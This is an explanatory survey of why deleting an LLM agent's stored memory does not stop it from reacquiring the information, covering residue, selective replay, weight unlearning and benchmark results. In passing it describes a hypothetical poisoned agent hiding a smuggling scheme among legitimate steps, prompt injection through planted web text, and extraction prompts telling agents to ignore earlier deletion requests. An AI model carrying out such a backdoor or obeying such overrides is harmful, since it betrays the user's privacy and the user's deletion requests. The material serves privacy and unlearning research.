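# Forgetting in LLM agents: why deleting stored memory does not stop an agent from reacquiring it

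## LLM agents, their memory and requests to forget

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. Many agents record what they have seen and done so that they do better on the next attempt. Sometimes an agent's owner wants to delete part of this record because it contains an address, a password or a route through somebody's house. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure Forgetting* that deleting the memory "without imposing behavioral constraints" is insufficient, because the agent may acquire it again. For example, if a household robot's record of what is in a cupboard is deleted but the robot still works in the same house, it will sooner or later pass the cupboard and record the contents again.

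### The agent loop

The risk comes from how these agents learn, which Ye and colleagues describe as a five-step loop. The agent observes its situation, such as the text of a task and a list of objects within reach, and takes an action. The environment returns a reward, a number that reflects how well the action served the task. The agent then writes the situation, action and reward to its memory, typically a JSON file (a plain-text format for structured data). At the next attempt, the program adds this accumulated experience to the prompt, the text that the language model receives, so the model can use it when choosing its actions.

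An LLM's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, hold what it learned in training. In this design the weights stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent learns only through changes to the file.

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) traces the design back to two earlier systems. ReAct, from 2022, had a model alternate written reasoning with actions, which left a readable trail that also served as short-term memory. Reflexion, from 2023, added written self-criticism after each attempt and stored it for the next one. Du also points out that an agent's decisions determine what goes into its memory, which in turn shapes its later decisions. Deleting an entry therefore leaves in place the behaviour that produced it.

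Commercial products work in much the same way. The documentation of Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files kept outside the model, on storage that the application's developer controls. Claude, Anthropic's model, checks the directory before it starts a task, writes down what it learns as it works, and reads the files back in later conversations. A delete command can remove any file. But the interface also adds an instruction to the prompt that tells the model to keep recording its progress and thoughts in memory, and that instruction remains after the deletion.

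### States, trajectories and environments

Researchers describe requests to forget using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting for reward. A task from AlfWorld, a simulated home that an agent explores through text, illustrates all of these terms. The agent must put a cool mug in a cabinet. It reads that the kitchen has several numbered cabinets, a stove and a toaster, and it issues commands to move around and handle objects.

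- A **state** is the situation the agent is in at one step, such as standing at cabinet 6 with the mug in hand.
- A **trajectory** is an ordered sequence of states and actions: pick up the mug, cool it in the fridge, carry it to cabinet 6, open the door, put it inside.
- The **environment** is the whole setting of the task. It takes in every state the kitchen allows, the possible actions, their effects and the rewards.
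- The **policy** is the agent's way of choosing an action, given its state, its memory and its instructions. Here the language model does the choosing.
- **Stored memory** is the set of records outside the weights that the program feeds back into later prompts, for instance an entry showing that cabinet 6 had room for the mug.

The terms apply more broadly than the kitchen example suggests. In their AlfWorld tests, Ye and colleagues treat a single item, such as a cabinet, as a state, and all the rooms that contain a bed as one kind of environment. For an agent that answers questions instead of moving around, a state is one question, an environment is a category of questions, and there are no trajectories. In practice, a state is the smallest thing that someone might ask the agent to forget.

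### What people ask an agent to forget

The forget target is whatever the request names. Ye and colleagues distinguish requests by the size of the target and illustrate each kind with an invented case.

Their example for a state is a self-driving car whose agent has learned its way around a city and, in the process, the locations of private homes and government facilities. One property owner invokes the right to data erasure. The agent must then forget both the place's identity and its role in navigation, so the car should no longer go there.

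Their example of a trajectory is a domestic robot's route from the living room to the medicine cabinet, which it follows whenever its owner mentions "pills". The sequence is sensitive, even though the individual places are not, because an intruder with remote access to the robot could infer from it that the owner has a medical condition. After a request to forget the trajectory, the robot may still visit each place on the route, but may no longer visit them in that order.

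The example of forgetting an environment is a delivery drone trained over several regions, including a coastal industrial zone where metal structures and strong winds required a particular way of flying. The zone closes and becomes restricted airspace. Anyone who obtained the agent's prompt history could now work out where the site is vulnerable, so everything the drone learned there must be forgotten, and it should perform in that zone as if it had never seen it. The example is a little odd, because an operator would presumably also want the drone to stay out of restricted airspace, which is a different rule from flying there as if it had no experience of the zone. The same paper formalises each kind of request as conditions on the agent's memory and on its later behaviour or performance.

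In all of these cases, the agent's owner starts the process after finding that some of the agent's experience has become sensitive or outdated. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, add more everyday cases. A user may withdraw consent for the use of a home address mid-session or paste in a secret by accident. The agent may also read a web page where an attacker has planted text to manipulate it, which a detector flags only afterwards. Yao and colleagues consider this last case the common one. No user has seen the forget target in this case, and the request comes from an operator or another program.

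*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, for organisations that process personal data with agents. It lists memory among the vulnerabilities of these systems, discusses how people exercise their data rights under that heading, and includes strict retention periods and memory sanitisation among its measures. Du also counts support for deletion requests among the design goals of a memory system, but notes that this goal conflicts with usefulness, which tempts designers to store everything.

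### Unlearning and the reference agent

Deletion removes only the stored record of the forget target, while unlearning aims to remove the target's influence on what the agent says and does. Researchers usually judge whether unlearning has worked by comparing the agent with a reference agent, which is identical except that it never encountered the forget target. Yao and colleagues call the reference agent a twin and require the two agents' future behaviour to be indistinguishable. Ye and colleagues similarly require the agent's policy to be close to that of an agent that has never seen the information.

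For a model's weights, the reference is a second model trained from scratch without the data in question, which is often too expensive to produce. For a running agent, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, suggest replaying the agent's history without the target event and holding the other inputs fixed where feasible. This can be difficult because removing one event can change the ones that follow. Had the agent never opened cabinet 6, it might have tried cabinet 5, found something else there and acted differently for the rest of the day. Yao and colleagues assume that the environment can be restored from a snapshot, which is easier in a simulation than in the real world. Ye and colleagues built their reference for a simple grid world by keeping the target out of every prompt, in training and in use.

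Testing only whether an agent matches the reference on the forget target would be too easy. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that an agent can avoid leaking private facts by refusing every request about a person or switching off its tools. Researchers therefore also track the success rate, the share of tasks the agent still completes.

### Why removing knowledge from the weights is a different problem

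Machine unlearning predates LLM agents. In the standard setup, researchers take a trained model and a set of examples to forget, then adjust the weights until the model behaves as though it had never trained on those examples. They check the result largely by questioning the model and trying to extract the forgotten material.

Ye and colleagues set themselves a different task, which is to regulate what an agent does while leaving the LLM untouched. Their reason is partly practical: the agent's owner can query the model and use its answers but has no access to its weights. (Unlearning in reinforcement learning also targets behaviour, though it works by changing the weights of the agent's own network.)

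Cleaning the weights is not enough to make an agent forget a fact, even for an owner with full access to them. Lin and colleagues identify three channels through which an agent can get a fact: the weights, the persistent memory and calls to tools such as web search. A model that no longer answers a sensitive question from its own knowledge may still fetch the answer through one of the other channels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, use the term "backflow" for the movement of content between weights and memory. Notes left in memory bring the deleted content back into the prompts of a cleaned model. A model that still holds the fact in its weights can also state it in conversation, and the agent then saves it as a new memory. Their definition of unlearning for agents therefore requires something to prevent the agent from writing the target back into memory, a condition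 that is unnecessary when defining unlearning for weights alone.

An agent could also pass every test of what it knows and still carry out a harmful sequence of actions. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical household agent trained on a poisoned example. In the example, the agent puts an alarm clock on a desk, but between the legitimate steps it also runs the microwave as part of a scheme to smuggle out a hidden object. Running a microwave is harmless in itself, and forbidding it would interfere with ordinary cooking tasks. There is no fact to erase either, because the harm lies in the sequence.

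Shi and Wang object to Ye and colleagues' approach on this ground, arguing that an agent with unchanged weights can still reproduce the trajectory. The objection is strong when the behaviour came from training, as it did with the microwave. It is weaker when the experience only ever existed in a memory file, because the weights then hold no trace of it. Even then, a competent agent that has lost the file can usually work out the same route again.

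### Residue and reacquisition

Deletion can fail because something survives it or because the agent acquires the same information again. The first failure is residue, the influence of the forget target that remains in summaries, plans, caches or weights after the record is gone. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) uses the phrase "forgetting residue" for a secret that stays recoverable from an agent's memory despite deletion. In an example from Du, a user corrects the date format three times, and the agent condenses the three records into a general note that the user prefers day before month. Deleting the three records leaves the note in place. Residue need not be readable, and Xu and colleagues observe that it may show only in the agent's decisions.

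The second failure is reacquisition, in which the agent obtains the forget target again after deletion by revisiting it, being told about it or looking it up. Suppose the owner of the kitchen agent erases every trace of cabinet 6, including summaries and plans. The next task also requires a cabinet, and the list of objects in the room still includes cabinet 6. The agent opens it and stores a new memory entry about it.

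ChatGPT's memory feature shows both residue and reacquisition on a small scale. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the service keeps saved memories separately from chats, so a user who deletes only a chat may leave behind a memory that came from it. If a user turns the feature off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new remembered information from chats still in the history. One could also call those old chats residue, since they were in the system all along, but this counts as reacquisition because ChatGPT reads them and records information from them anew.

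The two failures need different tests. Inspecting memory right after deletion can find residue but cannot show what the agent will record later. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a test suite for agents, therefore tracks the stored memory before deletion, after deletion and after a later write.

Another difference is that residue makes an agent behave unlike the reference agent, a twin that never met the target, while reacquisition may not. The twin could also open cabinet 6 if it were sent into the same kitchen with the same mug, so even thorough cleaning cannot prevent reacquisition. Preventing it takes a behavioural constraint, a rule that limits what the agent may do in future so that it does not reacquire the target. Such a rule needs limits too, and Xu and colleagues would have each removal request specify when reintroduction is authorised. For example, someone who has an agent erase a home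 address and types it in again a week later to receive a parcel presumably wants the agent to use it.

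## What remains after a memory record is deleted

In an example from *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a user called Alice gives her agent a new door code, 74200. At the end of the day, the agent summarises what happened and also saves the code in a separate note. A week later it draws on the summary for a profile of Alice. If Alice then asks it to forget her message and the program deletes only that message, the summary, the note and the profile still contain the code.

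A session that is still running holds more copies of the deleted information. The message remains in the conversation that the program sends to the model at each step, and the agent may later recreate the memory record from it. The agent may also be carrying out a plan that contains the information, such as a courier booking with the code in the delivery instructions.

The model's cached computations also depend on the code. As a model reads text, it computes a set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them when it processes later tokens. Serving software stores these numbers in the KV cache so the model does not have to reread the whole conversation at every step. Each token's numbers depend on the tokens before it, so the code affects the cached numbers for all later text, including sentences that never mention it.

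### Copies in stored memory

How often a secret survives in stored memory depends largely on how the agent writes its summaries. *AfterDeleteBench* makes a summary by joining the raw records word for word, then deletes the record that contained the secret. When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, still reveals the secret in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that were never given the secret never produce it.

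*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* tested whether planted secrets (random strings of letters and digits) could be recovered after deletion. A model summarized each session's key facts, and this step dropped most of the secrets. Deleting only the raw record left about 20% of the secrets recoverable, the same share as deleting nothing. Rewriting, dropping or redacting the summary as well left none recoverable.

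A secret can also survive in pieces. When *AfterDeleteBench* stored the parts of a code in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them, three small models reassembled the exact code in 62–99% of cases.

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write the memory. The model copied 60 of them exactly into a summary or note. After ordinary deletion, someone with all the files could recover 70 of the 71. Some of the remaining copies matter mainly if the files are stolen. For example, deleted rows remain in unused parts of a database file, and mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, writes the text of a deleted memory into a separate history table. Summaries and notes are a more direct problem because the program feeds them back into prompts. Encrypting every item and destroying only the deleted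 message's key still left 67 secrets recoverable, all through the model's own copies.

Linera makes the encryption key for each summary or note depend on the keys for everything the model saw while writing it. Destroying a message's key therefore makes every item whose key depends on it unreadable, without anyone having to find those items first. In testing, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. But Linera also destroys items that used nothing from the message, if the message was in the prompt when the model wrote them.

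If a memory draws on *f* messages and the user wants a random share *p* of all messages forgotten, the memory has a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f* of surviving. When *p* is 1%, a note that draws on four messages survives about 96% of the time, and a summary that draws on 100 messages survives about 37% of the time. In the experiments, forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the memories written from whole sessions, but only 3.8% of those written from four messages at a time. The agent could then rewrite the lost memories from the surviving messages, which restored the quality of its answers.

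Even deleting a secret and every record derived from it may not remove it from memory, because other records can imply it. For *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations, along with ordinary messages that together reveal each secret. In one case, the user wants the agent to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. A contract still names the firm, a filing names its owner, and notes about a dinner name the owner's husband.

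After the disclosure of each secret and everything derived from it were deleted, a model given the relevant remaining records still identified 85–99% of the secrets in a multiple-choice test. The agents, which had to search for those records themselves, identified only 17–77% because they often missed the right ones. An agent's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that the secret can't be recovered from its memory.

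The researchers planted these trails deliberately, so the figures do not measure how often such trails occur in real conversations. A reference agent that never heard the disclosure would hold the same records and could draw the same conclusion. The deletion therefore succeeded if the standard is matching that agent, though a user who wanted the secret gone would probably disagree.

### Forgetting in a running session

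Yao and colleagues tested what happens when a session continues after a request to delete information. The goal, which they call execution-state unlearning, is to bring the session to the state it would have reached without that information. That state includes the conversation, summaries, plans and KV cache.

The evaluation used 280 episodes built from three existing test suites. LongMemEval, which tests the long-term memory of chat assistants, supplied 100 episodes in which the target came from the memory file. ToolSandbox, which tests tool use, supplied 100 in which the target was an identifier in a tool's output. The other 80 came from AgentDojo, which tests attacks through planted text, and covered messaging, office work, banking and travel.

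Each episode began with ordinary steps. The researchers then introduced the target and had the agent use it in an answer and, depending on the suite, in a summary or plan. They copied the resulting state, applied a different forgetting method to each copy and gave the agent a new task, such as scheduling an appointment near the user's home. They counted a leak if the target appeared in the answer, in a tool call or in a new memory entry.

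The table shows the share of episodes with a leak in each suite. It also gives the average distance between the agent's tool calls and the reference agent's, where 0 means no difference, and the average number of tokens the model had to reprocess. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Method | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo | Distance from reference | Tokens recomputed |
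|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 36 |
| Instruct the model to forget | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 55 |
| Remove the source text only | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove the source and everything derived from it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 36 |
| Strike out the target's wording and rebuild | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 220 |
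| Selective replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 133 |
| Full reset, reusing the cache from before the target | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 202 |
| Full reset (the reference agent) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1,235 |

Deleting the memory record had no effect on leakage, which stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. Removing the source text did little to reduce leakage in two of the suites, because the model's summary and plan repeated the target. Removing everything derived from the source stopped the leaks, but also removed summaries and plans that the reference agent would have had.

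An agent instructed to forget a target can still reveal it. The instruction seems to work fairly well in the table, and perfectly on AgentDojo, but the AgentDojo task never called for the target. The researchers therefore put six probes to the same state in 30 episodes per suite, including the original task, a direct question, a request to list what the agent knew and a question about what it had been told to forget. The instructed agent leaked the target under at least one probe in every episode. The question about what it had been told to forget was enough on its own in 87–100% of episodes. This is not very surprising, since the instruction names the target and so puts another copy in the prompt.

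Information-flow filters also failed to prevent leaks on their own. Such a filter tracks where data came from and stops sensitive data from reaching certain outputs, in this case tool arguments that hold identifiers. It does not remove the target from a session that already contains it. With the filter alone, the agent still leaked through free text in 92–100% of episodes. Combining the filter with selective replay reduced leaks to zero.

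### Acting on a revoked preference

These figures all depend on finding the target's wording in the agent's output, so they would miss an agent that acts on the target without mentioning it. To test for this, Yao and colleagues had the agent choose between two nearly equivalent providers after the user had ruled one out and later revoked that preference. They ran 30 episodes, each with the providers in both orders.

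After the memory record was deleted, the agent still avoided the formerly excluded provider in 100% of episodes, compared with 32% for the reference agent. It never stated the reason. Avoidance was also 100% when the agent was instructed to forget, and removing the source text lowered it only to 80%. An even split would have been the wrong baseline, because the reference agent chose this provider about two thirds of the time.

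Avoidance also stayed at 100% when the researchers removed the target's wording and rebuilt the session. When they added the excluded brand's name to the list of forbidden strings, avoidance fell to 35%, close to the reference. This fix requires knowing in advance which words express the preference, but a model often paraphrases a preference in its own notes. Selective replay doesn't need such a list, and it matched the reference at 32%.

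### Replaying the session without the target

Selective replay treats forgetting as going back to the moment before the target arrived and running the rest of the session again.

1. While the agent works, the program records which earlier items each new item came from. It also saves checkpoints, which mark points in the session to which it can return.
2. When a request arrives, the program looks up the target's source and the step at which it first entered the session.
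3. The program restores the latest checkpoint before that step. It cuts the KV cache off at that point and loads a matching snapshot of the environment.
4. It feeds the later observations to the agent again in order, with the target removed and everything else unchanged. The agent produces new answers, summaries and plans as it goes.
5. Tools that only read data run again on the snapshot or return their recorded results. Tools with outside effects, such as payments, run in a simulated form, and the program matches the identifiers of the calls so that no real action happens twice.

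Removing only the target's own entries from the cache would take less compute. Yao and colleagues tried this, but the agent still leaked in up to 93% of episodes because the model had computed the surrounding entries with the target in context. The removal also made the agent's tool calls differ more from the reference agent's than if it had forgotten nothing.

### How many steps forgetting takes

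The cost of replay depends on how recently the target arrived. Let *T* be the number of steps in the session and τ (tau) the step at which the target entered. Yao and colleagues describe the session as a sequence of states,

*R*ₜ = *F*(*R*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where *R*ₜ is the agent's full state after step *t*, *o*ₜ is what it observes at that step and *F* is the combined working of the model and the program around it. They prove that exact forgetting needs *T* − τ + 1 recomputed steps in the worst case and that selective replay can achieve this number.

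In a 20-step session where the target enters at step 17, the agent and the reference agent have identical states through step 16, because they start from the same state and receive the same observations. The program can therefore reuse the state after step 16. The target may have affected every state from step 17 on, so in the worst case none of the reference agent's states after steps 17 through 20 are stored. Each run of *F* produces only one new state, so computing the state after step 20 takes at least four runs (20 − 17 + 1). Replay takes exactly four, while a full reset takes 20.

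If the target had entered at step 2, replay would take 19 steps and save almost nothing. The number of steps also depends on where the last checkpoint is. If the last one before step 17 was at step 14, the program must replay six steps, though it still reaches the same final state.

Selective replay recomputed about one-ninth as many tokens as a full reset (133 against 1,235), but reusing the cache from before the target reduced the reset's total to 202. The remaining advantage comes from later turns unrelated to the target, which the model can read in again without regenerating them. By design, half of the turns after the target were unrelated to it, and the test software had a record of which ones. In sessions without such turns, selective replay and a reset that reuses the cache recompute the same number of tokens.

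The first of the proof's three assumptions is that the model is deterministic, or that the program can fix its source of randomness. With matching random seeds, replay reproduced the reference agent's output token for token in all 450 trials.

The second assumption is that later observations would have been the same without the target. This is plausible for observations that come from a file or database, but less so for those that come from people. Replay uses the messages that Alice actually sent, though she might have written different ones to an assistant that did not know her door code.

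The third is that no irreversible outside action followed the target. Replay cannot recall an email that the agent has already sent.

The program needs a log of past observations to replay them, and this log contains the target. The operator must therefore clean the log too, or the target will remain there after the memory record is deleted.

### Information moving between weights and memory

Replay does not change the model's weights, so it cannot remove the target information if the weights also hold it. Wang and colleagues address this case with synchronized backflow unlearning, which removes the information from memory and then from the weights.

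The program first puts the target's records on a blocklist that every search checks. It then follows a graph of what the agent derived from those records and removes items that depend only on them. It keeps items that other records also support, but removes their links to the deleted records and marks affected reflections as outdated.

The next step is to train the model further, using the correct answers for examples it should retain. For examples it should forget, training pushes its outputs towards those of a randomly initialised network, so that it becomes uncertain instead of confidently wrong. Memory is cleaned before this training because a search of uncleaned memory during training could bring the target back into the model's input, and the model might learn it again.

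Wang and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. Using 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, they measured accuracy on the questions to be forgotten and on unseen test questions. They also computed a privacy score, which is 1 when an attacker cannot tell whether a question was in the training data.

| Treatment | Accuracy on questions to forget | Accuracy on unseen questions | Privacy score |
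|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Memory only | 86% | 88% | 0.76 |
| Weights only | 74% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Both | 73% | 93% | 0.90 |

Treating both the weights and the memory gave the best privacy score, which supports the argument for coordinating them. The fall in accuracy came almost entirely from treating the weights. But in a separate test of the memory, cleaning it reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions from 78% to 14%.

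It is less clear that the treated agent resembles one that never saw the questions. This medical model got about 90% of unseen exam questions right, so an agent that had never seen the questions to be forgotten would presumably do about as well on them. The treated agent got only 73% right, which suggests that training suppressed answers it could otherwise have worked out. The method also leaves out tools such as web search, which Lin and colleagues include in their benchmark.

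### Requests to forget in ordinary language

The methods so far start from a precise specification of what to remove, but a user is more likely to ask in conversation and leave the agent to work out which records to delete. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with Bemula, a benchmark of 135 requests across 50 invented multi-session conversations.

A user may ask an agent to forget one or more specific facts, a whole category of facts, such as those about the user's finances, or everything from a certain month. A user may also ask it to forget a conclusion that it could draw from other facts, or to replace an old fact with a new one.

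Each conversation has a control version in which small talk replaces the request. The researchers asked the agent the same questions in both versions. They gave credit for forgetting only if the agent could answer in the control, except where a new fact replaced an old one. Without this rule, a system that never stored the fact would appear to have forgotten it.

The 1,742 questions also cover unrelated facts that the agent should keep and similar facts that it should still be able to learn. Other questions are attempts to extract the deleted fact, for example by asking the agent to confirm a guess or telling it to ignore earlier deletion requests. A language model graded the answers, and a human annotator agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled items.

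The researchers tested six memory systems, plus a plain model with the whole conversation in its prompt, each with up to three language models. No combination passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. Passing is demanding because an agent must correctly answer every question about a request, about 12 on average, as well as three questions about unrelated facts. The agents succeeded on 7–54% of individual questions about the forgotten facts and resisted 5–36% of the extraction attempts.

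Most of the memory systems have no way to act on a request to forget something. The simplest one stores the request like any other message. For example, storing "Please forget that I had a routine physical examination in December 2024" adds another copy of the fact to memory. Another, SimpleMem, condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them.

Only LangMem has a separate removal function that works during a conversation, and the researchers had to switch it on. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, the function deleted too much, including a street address that nobody had asked it to forget, and the agent answered only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent answered 74% of them.

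Like the models in the instruction test by Yao and colleagues, the plain model can only follow a prompt instruction to forget. The models here are much newer, but such instructions are still unreliable. The plain model succeeded on 27% of the forgetting questions with GPT-5.6-Luna and 54% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When the question began by telling it to disregard earlier deletion requests, it withheld the fact in only 10% and 25% of cases, respectively.

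The systems did best on requests to replace a fact. With these two models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value usually stayed in storage, and no system blocked more than 31% of the attempts to extract it.

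## How an agent reacquires an erased experience

If a deletion left no residue at all, which selective replay comes close to achieving, the agent would be in the same position as before it first encountered the target. It found the target from that position once, so it could find it again.

### The argument

The claim that deletion is not enough rests on three premises.

1. The environment is unchanged, so the target is still where the agent found it.
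2. The agent's policy still favours the route that led there.
3. The agent still records what it meets.

If all three are true, the agent takes the route again, meets the target and stores a new record of it. The route can be a web search, which Lin and colleagues count among the ways an agent can get a fact. Better deletion does not prevent this. Even Yao and colleagues' proof for selective replay covers only the observations already in the session's log, not later ones.

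The conclusion follows from the premises, so its usefulness depends on how often they hold. The premise about the policy is the least secure, because an agent's choices depend partly on its memory. Deletion doesn't change the task, the layout of the environment or the model's training, so if these led the agent to the target, they will lead it there again. If a stored record led it there, such as a note that mugs fit in cabinet 6, deleting the record may make a return less likely. Deleting a warning against going there makes a return more likely.

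Ye and colleagues claim only that the agent "may" reacquire the memory. This is plausible, but anyone deciding whether to restrict an agent's behaviour also needs to know roughly how likely reacquisition is.

### A three-by-three grid

In a small enough environment, the agent can restore the erased record on its first run. Here the agent must get from middle-left to middle-right, and its owner has erased the centre cell from its memory.

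| Top left | Top middle | Top right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Centre (erased) | Goal |
| Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right |

The agent can see the whole grid, moves one cell at a time (never diagonally) and loses a point for each move. On an earlier run it moved right twice and stored a record of each move. Both records mention the centre, so the owner deletes both.

On the next run, the route through the centre takes two moves and the shortest way round takes four (up, right, right, down). The agent moves right into the centre and records the cell. It then moves right again to the goal and records that too. The memory file now holds the same two records as before the deletion.

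An agent can do this without planning well. If it picks each move at random from those available until it reaches the goal, with no preference for the old route, it still has a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of entering the centre on the way. (This figure comes from setting the chance for each cell equal to the average of its neighbours' chances and solving the equations.) Over two such runs, the chance of entering the centre at least once is about 98%.

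Whether deletion is enough depends on the target's location. If the owner had erased the top-left corner instead, deletion would have been enough, because an agent that takes the shortest route would never have gone back there.

### When an agent only sometimes meets the target

Many targets lie between these extremes: the agent passes them on some runs and not on others. Let *p* be the chance that the agent meets and records the target on a single run. The chance that it does not is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it does not on any of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it has reacquired the target by the end is therefore

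1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.05 and the agent makes 50 runs, this is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 0.92.

| Chance per run (*p*) | After 10 runs | After 50 runs | After 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.89 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

An agent can lower *p* by visiting the target less often or by recording less of what it sees. An agent that visits the target on 10% of runs and records it on half of those visits also has a *p* of 0.05.

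The calculation can mislead if *p* differs between agents. Imagine 100 robots, half of which pass the target on 10% of their runs while the others never do. The average *p* is 5%, which predicts that 92% of the robots will have reacquired the target after 50 runs each, but only about half will have.

Grid-world tests by Ye and colleagues give an idea of how widely an agent's rate of crossing a target cell can vary. They chose ten pairs of start and end points near the cell and ran each pair ten times. Before unlearning, the agent crossed the cell on 93–99% of runs, depending on the model and the type of prompt. An agent that had never seen the cell crossed it on 1–2% of runs.

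The lower figure may overstate how well deletion works by itself, because the researchers kept the cell out of that agent's prompts both before and during the runs, which may have steered it away. An agent that has lost its records but can see the whole grid might cross the cell in anywhere from 1% to 99% of runs. Even at 1%, it would have a 63% chance of crossing the cell at least once in 100 runs.

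### When deletion is enough

Deletion alone is enough if any one of four conditions holds.

- The target was a one-off event. Someone reads out a login code that works only once, the agent stores it and the owner deletes the record. Nobody will read out that code again.
- The environment has changed. If the owner has emptied the cupboard, the robot can go back and record only that it is empty.
- The agent has no reason to return. An assistant that looked up a clinic's address for one appointment may never have another task that involves the clinic.
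- The agent no longer writes to memory. It may still see the target and use it during a task, but it keeps no record afterwards.

ChatGPT's temporary chats are an example of the last condition. According to OpenAI, they do not create or update memories, even when the user lets them draw on existing ones. If the user later saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat and can contribute to memory.

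A narrower option is to block the agent from recording the target while letting it record everything else. *AfterDeleteBench* includes a filter that stores a keyed fingerprint of the deleted value, which is a code computed from the value with a secret key. The filter computes a code in the same way for every proposed memory entry and rejects the entry if the codes match. It blocked every attempt to write the deleted value back and let through all 20 harmless entries that resembled it. But it recognises only exact copies, so a change in capital letters or spacing gets past it. It would also be hard to apply to a route through a house, which has no fixed wording.

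The blocklist that Wang and colleagues use has a different gap. It lists the identifiers of deleted records, not their content. If the agent encountered the same fact again, the new record would have a new identifier, and the blocklist would presumably not block it.

### Learning agents that repeated forgotten mistakes

Researchers saw agents repeat experiences they had forgotten before LLM agents existed. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied deep Q-networks, agents in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. The network typically trains on a store of recent experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, it stops adding new examples of it to the store, and the old examples eventually drop out. The network then gradually loses what it learned from them, and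 the agent can repeat the mistake.

Adventure Seeker is a simple game built to show this. The player stands on a hill and can step left or right, with some random noise in each step. It earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The solution is to step right when below a certain height and left when above it. The agent quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it settled on always moving right, and it fell again. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent kept failing, eventually at a constant rate.

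Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates how likely a state is to lead to disaster within a few steps. During training, the agent's target value for an action becomes

*r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *λF*(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state and max *Q* is the estimated value of the best action *a*′ available there. *F* is the estimated danger of that state and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The second network trains on a permanent store of dangerous states, so it does not lose them. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs.

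This is good evidence that an agent will return to something it has forgotten if the environment and rewards still lead there. It is less direct evidence about deleted memories, because the agents forgot through changes to their weights. They also forgot a warning, which makes a return more likely than forgetting a neutral fact would. The remedy is awkward for anyone who wants an agent to forget, because it keeps a lasting record of what to avoid.

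Blocking an action does not necessarily stop an agent from trying it, either. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an overseer blocked a learning agent's catastrophic actions in video games, but in Pong the agent still attempted one about once every 100 episodes. The rate fell only when the researchers switched learning off, which they took as a sign that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned.

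### How stored experience steers LLM agents

LLM agents learn from their own experience mainly through stored records. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely agents follow these records. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini: one that writes code to answer questions about health records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies network attacks. For each new task, the agent received one to four records of similar past tasks as examples.

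The more a new task resembled the one in the retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembled the recorded output. The researchers call this experience-following. It applied to mistakes as well. An agent copied a wrong answer from memory and stored its own wrong answer, passing the error on to later tasks.

This complicates the reacquisition argument. A record of the old route makes the agent more likely to take it again, so deleting the record may lower the chance of a return. Once the agent has gone back, however, the new record makes further visits more likely. In the calculation above, *p* may therefore be low until the first return and higher from then on. Records of similar tasks could also lead the agent along much the same route, even if none of them mentions the target.

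Xiong and colleagues also show why owners may be reluctant to turn memory off. Compared with a fixed set of starting examples, a memory that added only runs with correct results raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 17% to 39% and the driving agent's success rate from 41% to 51%. Both agents did worse when they stored every run than when they used the fixed set. But storing only successful runs would not prevent reacquisition in the grid example, because the route through the centre is a success and would be stored.

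The study shows how records influence behaviour, but not how often an agent finds a deleted target again, because the agents were not told to forget anything specific.

### Memories rebuilt from old chats

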